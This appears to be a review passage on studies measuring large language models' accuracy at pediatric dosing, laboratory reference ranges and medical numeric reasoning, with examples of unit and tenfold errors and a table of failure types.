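Children's doses usually depend on their weight, so each child needs a separate calculation. Levin, Orkaby and colleagues (2025), in *Can large language models assist with pediatric dosing accuracy?*, give the example of a 10 kg child who needs 10 mg of the painkiller dipyrone per kilogram. The bottle contains 1.25 g in 5 mL:

dose = 10 kg × 10 mg/kg = 100 mg

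concentration = 1,250 mg / 5 mL = 250 mg/mL

volume = 100 / 250 = 0.4 mL

If the decimal point is one place off, a child who should get 0.4 mL of a liquid medicine (100 mg) gets 4 mL (1,000 mg). Either amount fits in an ordinary syringe, so the larger one may not look wrong. By contrast, an adult who normally takes two tablets would probably question an instruction to take twenty.

A dose ten times too high can easily be dangerous. For example, a normal dose of regular-strength Tylenol (paracetamol) is 650 mg, and the label's limit is 3,250 mg in 24 hours, so ten times the normal dose is twice the daily limit at once. A dose ten times too low can also do harm if it leaves a serious infection almost untreated.

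### Studies of doses and reference intervals

Several studies tested models that are now out of date, so their results are mainly of historical interest. In *Large language models management of complex medication regimens*, clinicians judged 16.3% of GPT-4's recommendations and 57.1% of Claude 2's to be potentially life-threatening. Levin and colleagues gave nine dose calculations to 101 nurses and three models in 2024. GPT-4o and a Claude model got all nine right, Llama 3 8B got six, and the nurses averaged 93% correct.

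Meyer, Schömig and Streichert (2025), in *ChatGPT and reference intervals*, asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o for the normal ranges of laboratory tests, repeating each question many times. For a typical test, the standard deviation was 15.8% of the average for the upper limit and 26.5% for the lower limit. The true variation was probably greater, because the researchers excluded tests for which the models often changed units. Some answers had the wrong unit. For example, one gave the range for haematocrit, the share of blood made up of red cells, as 0.36 to 0.45% instead of 36 to 45%. In another answer, the model multiplied the normal range for a drug by the patient's weight.

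Models do much better when the normal range is in the text. Ye, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, gave three models 100 real blood counts with the ranges included. DeepSeek R1 misread one range when listing the abnormal values, the only such error the researchers recorded.

Perfect scores on the nine dose calculations do not show that models can check prescriptions reliably. In *Evaluating the Performance of AI Large Language Models*, Abu-Farha, Abuzaid and colleagues (2025) wrote 60 children's cases, half of them with a medication error. GPT-5 judged 81.7% of the cases correctly in English and 75.0% in Arabic, and GPT-4o judged 76.7% correctly in English. Only 12 of the 30 errors were wrong doses, so the test depends heavily on knowledge of drugs.

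Doses for patients with kidney failure are harder still, because experts often disagree. In 2025, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues asked six free chatbots for antibiotic doses for three imaginary patients (*User Beware*, 2026). Agreement with the researchers' reading of the literature ranged from 28% for Gemini to 94% for OpenEvidence, a chatbot for doctors. When the same person repeated a question, the recommended daily dose varied by up to 1,000%, so the highest dose was 11 times the lowest.

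In that study, one of Claude's answers contained a unit error that made the hourly dose per kilogram ten times too high. Claude recommended 320 to 400 mg a day for a 10 kg child and described this as 13 to 17 mg per kilogram per hour. Dividing the daily dose by 24 gives 13 to 17 mg per hour, so Claude had apparently not divided by the child's weight. The daily dose was also wrong, at less than half of what the literature supports.

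A better prompt can reduce such errors without eliminating them. *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care* describes a chatbot for dosing tacrolimus, a drug that helps prevent rejection of a transplanted kidney. Refining the chatbot's prompt cut the share of cases with a wrong final dose from 20.8% to 14.9%.

Models can get dosing questions wrong even when the arithmetic is easy. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoseBench, a set of 230 questions about taking paracetamol or ibuprofen. The right answer is yes, no, or that information is missing. Eight models, including the recent GPT-5.6-terra, scored between 44.8% and 62.2%, compared with 49.6% for always answering no. They approved between 14.0% and 60.5% of the doses that broke dosing rules.

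In one DoseBench question, a person wanted to take 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. GPT-4o-mini added the doses correctly and approved the plan because the total stayed within a daily limit of 4,000 mg. It failed to check the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg, and each dose was double that.

Adding the drugs' dosing rules to the prompt made all eight models more accurate, and GPT-5.6-terra's score rose from 54.8% to 67.0%. However, most models then became worse at recognising cases with missing information, and the share GPT-5.6-terra recognised fell from 78.6% to 66.7%. The models could explain their answers in only one or two sentences, so letting them write out more of their working might have helped.

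### Test results and patient harm

These results are not evidence that patients came to harm. The patients in Hambrick and colleagues' study were imaginary, and clinicians labelled recommendations "life-threatening" based on what could happen if someone followed them. A wrong answer harms a patient only if someone acts on it before anyone catches the mistake, and the benchmarks do not measure how often that happens.

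Ulutaş and Pekmezci (2026), in *Laboratory Medicine Decision Support*, tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 100 textbook cases. The models answered 94 to 96% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but 2 to 5% of their longer answers contained clearly unsafe or outdated advice. Ulutaş and Pekmezci warn that these results do not show how well the models would work in practice. Textbook cases are tidier than hospital records, and the cases may have been in the models' training data.

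### Failure by failure

The table shows which of the failures found in general tests also occur with medical text.

| Failure | Evidence in medicine |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic with long numbers | Unlikely to matter often, because most clinical numbers are short |
| Comparing close numbers | Occasional errors in medical text; the effect of closeness shown only in general text |
| Unfamiliar notation | Shown for abbreviations; shown only in general text for scientific notation |
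| Units | Shown in medical text |
| Selecting values | Shown in medical text |
| Counting | Shown in medical text |

**Arithmetic with long numbers.** Vital signs rarely have more than three digits. Some lab values are longer, such as a red blood cell count of 5,540,000 per microlitre in one of the MedCalc-Bench notes that Ye and colleagues reviewed, but doctors seldom multiply such numbers together. The number of steps in a calculation matters more than the length of the numbers. In note-style text, GPT-4.1-mini got 96.5% of one-step calculations right and 88.5% of three-step ones. A smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, fell from 65.0% to 27.5%.

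Calculation errors also remain in mid-sized models. When Ocampo Osorio and colleagues supplied the formula and the values, Qwen2.5-32B scored 83.5% when it did the arithmetic itself and 90.5% when it wrote code to do it. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the gain from code was small enough that it could be due to chance.

**Comparing close numbers.** A result just above a cut-off can change a diagnosis, so an error that is harmless elsewhere may matter here. Ocampo Osorio and colleagues found that models sometimes chose the band next to the correct one in a scoring table, as if they had put a 65-year-old in the group aged 45 to 64. It is unclear whether such errors are more common near the boundary, because neither this study nor the one by Nguyen and colleagues sorted errors by distance from it.

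In general tests, small models often failed to compare numbers written in different notations. Those tests did not use laboratory results, but laboratories also use scientific notation. For example, a white blood cell count of 9,900 per microlitre is the same as 9.9 × 10^9 per litre, so comparing the two requires interpreting an exponent and converting units.

**Units.** The invented conversions and the mislabelled hourly dose show that models make unit errors in medical answers. The risk is greater than in everyday text because the correct conversion factor can depend on the substance and records often omit the unit.

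Models are very good at finding a value when the question names the measurement and the time. They make more mistakes when they have to decide which value to use, as when GPT-4 mistook a haemoglobin result for albumin. DoseBench reports a related failure, in which a model answers even though the value it needs is missing.

**Counting** was GPT-5's weakest skill in ClinicNumRobBench. Some of the errors may come from missing definitions, since one question asks how often a patient had tachycardia (a fast heart rate) without giving a cut-off. But errors in reading single values also add up. GPT-5 retrieved 98.75% of values correctly from note-style text. If its errors were independent, it would read ten values without a mistake only 88% of the time, even before comparing or counting them. With structured records, a short program can count exactly.
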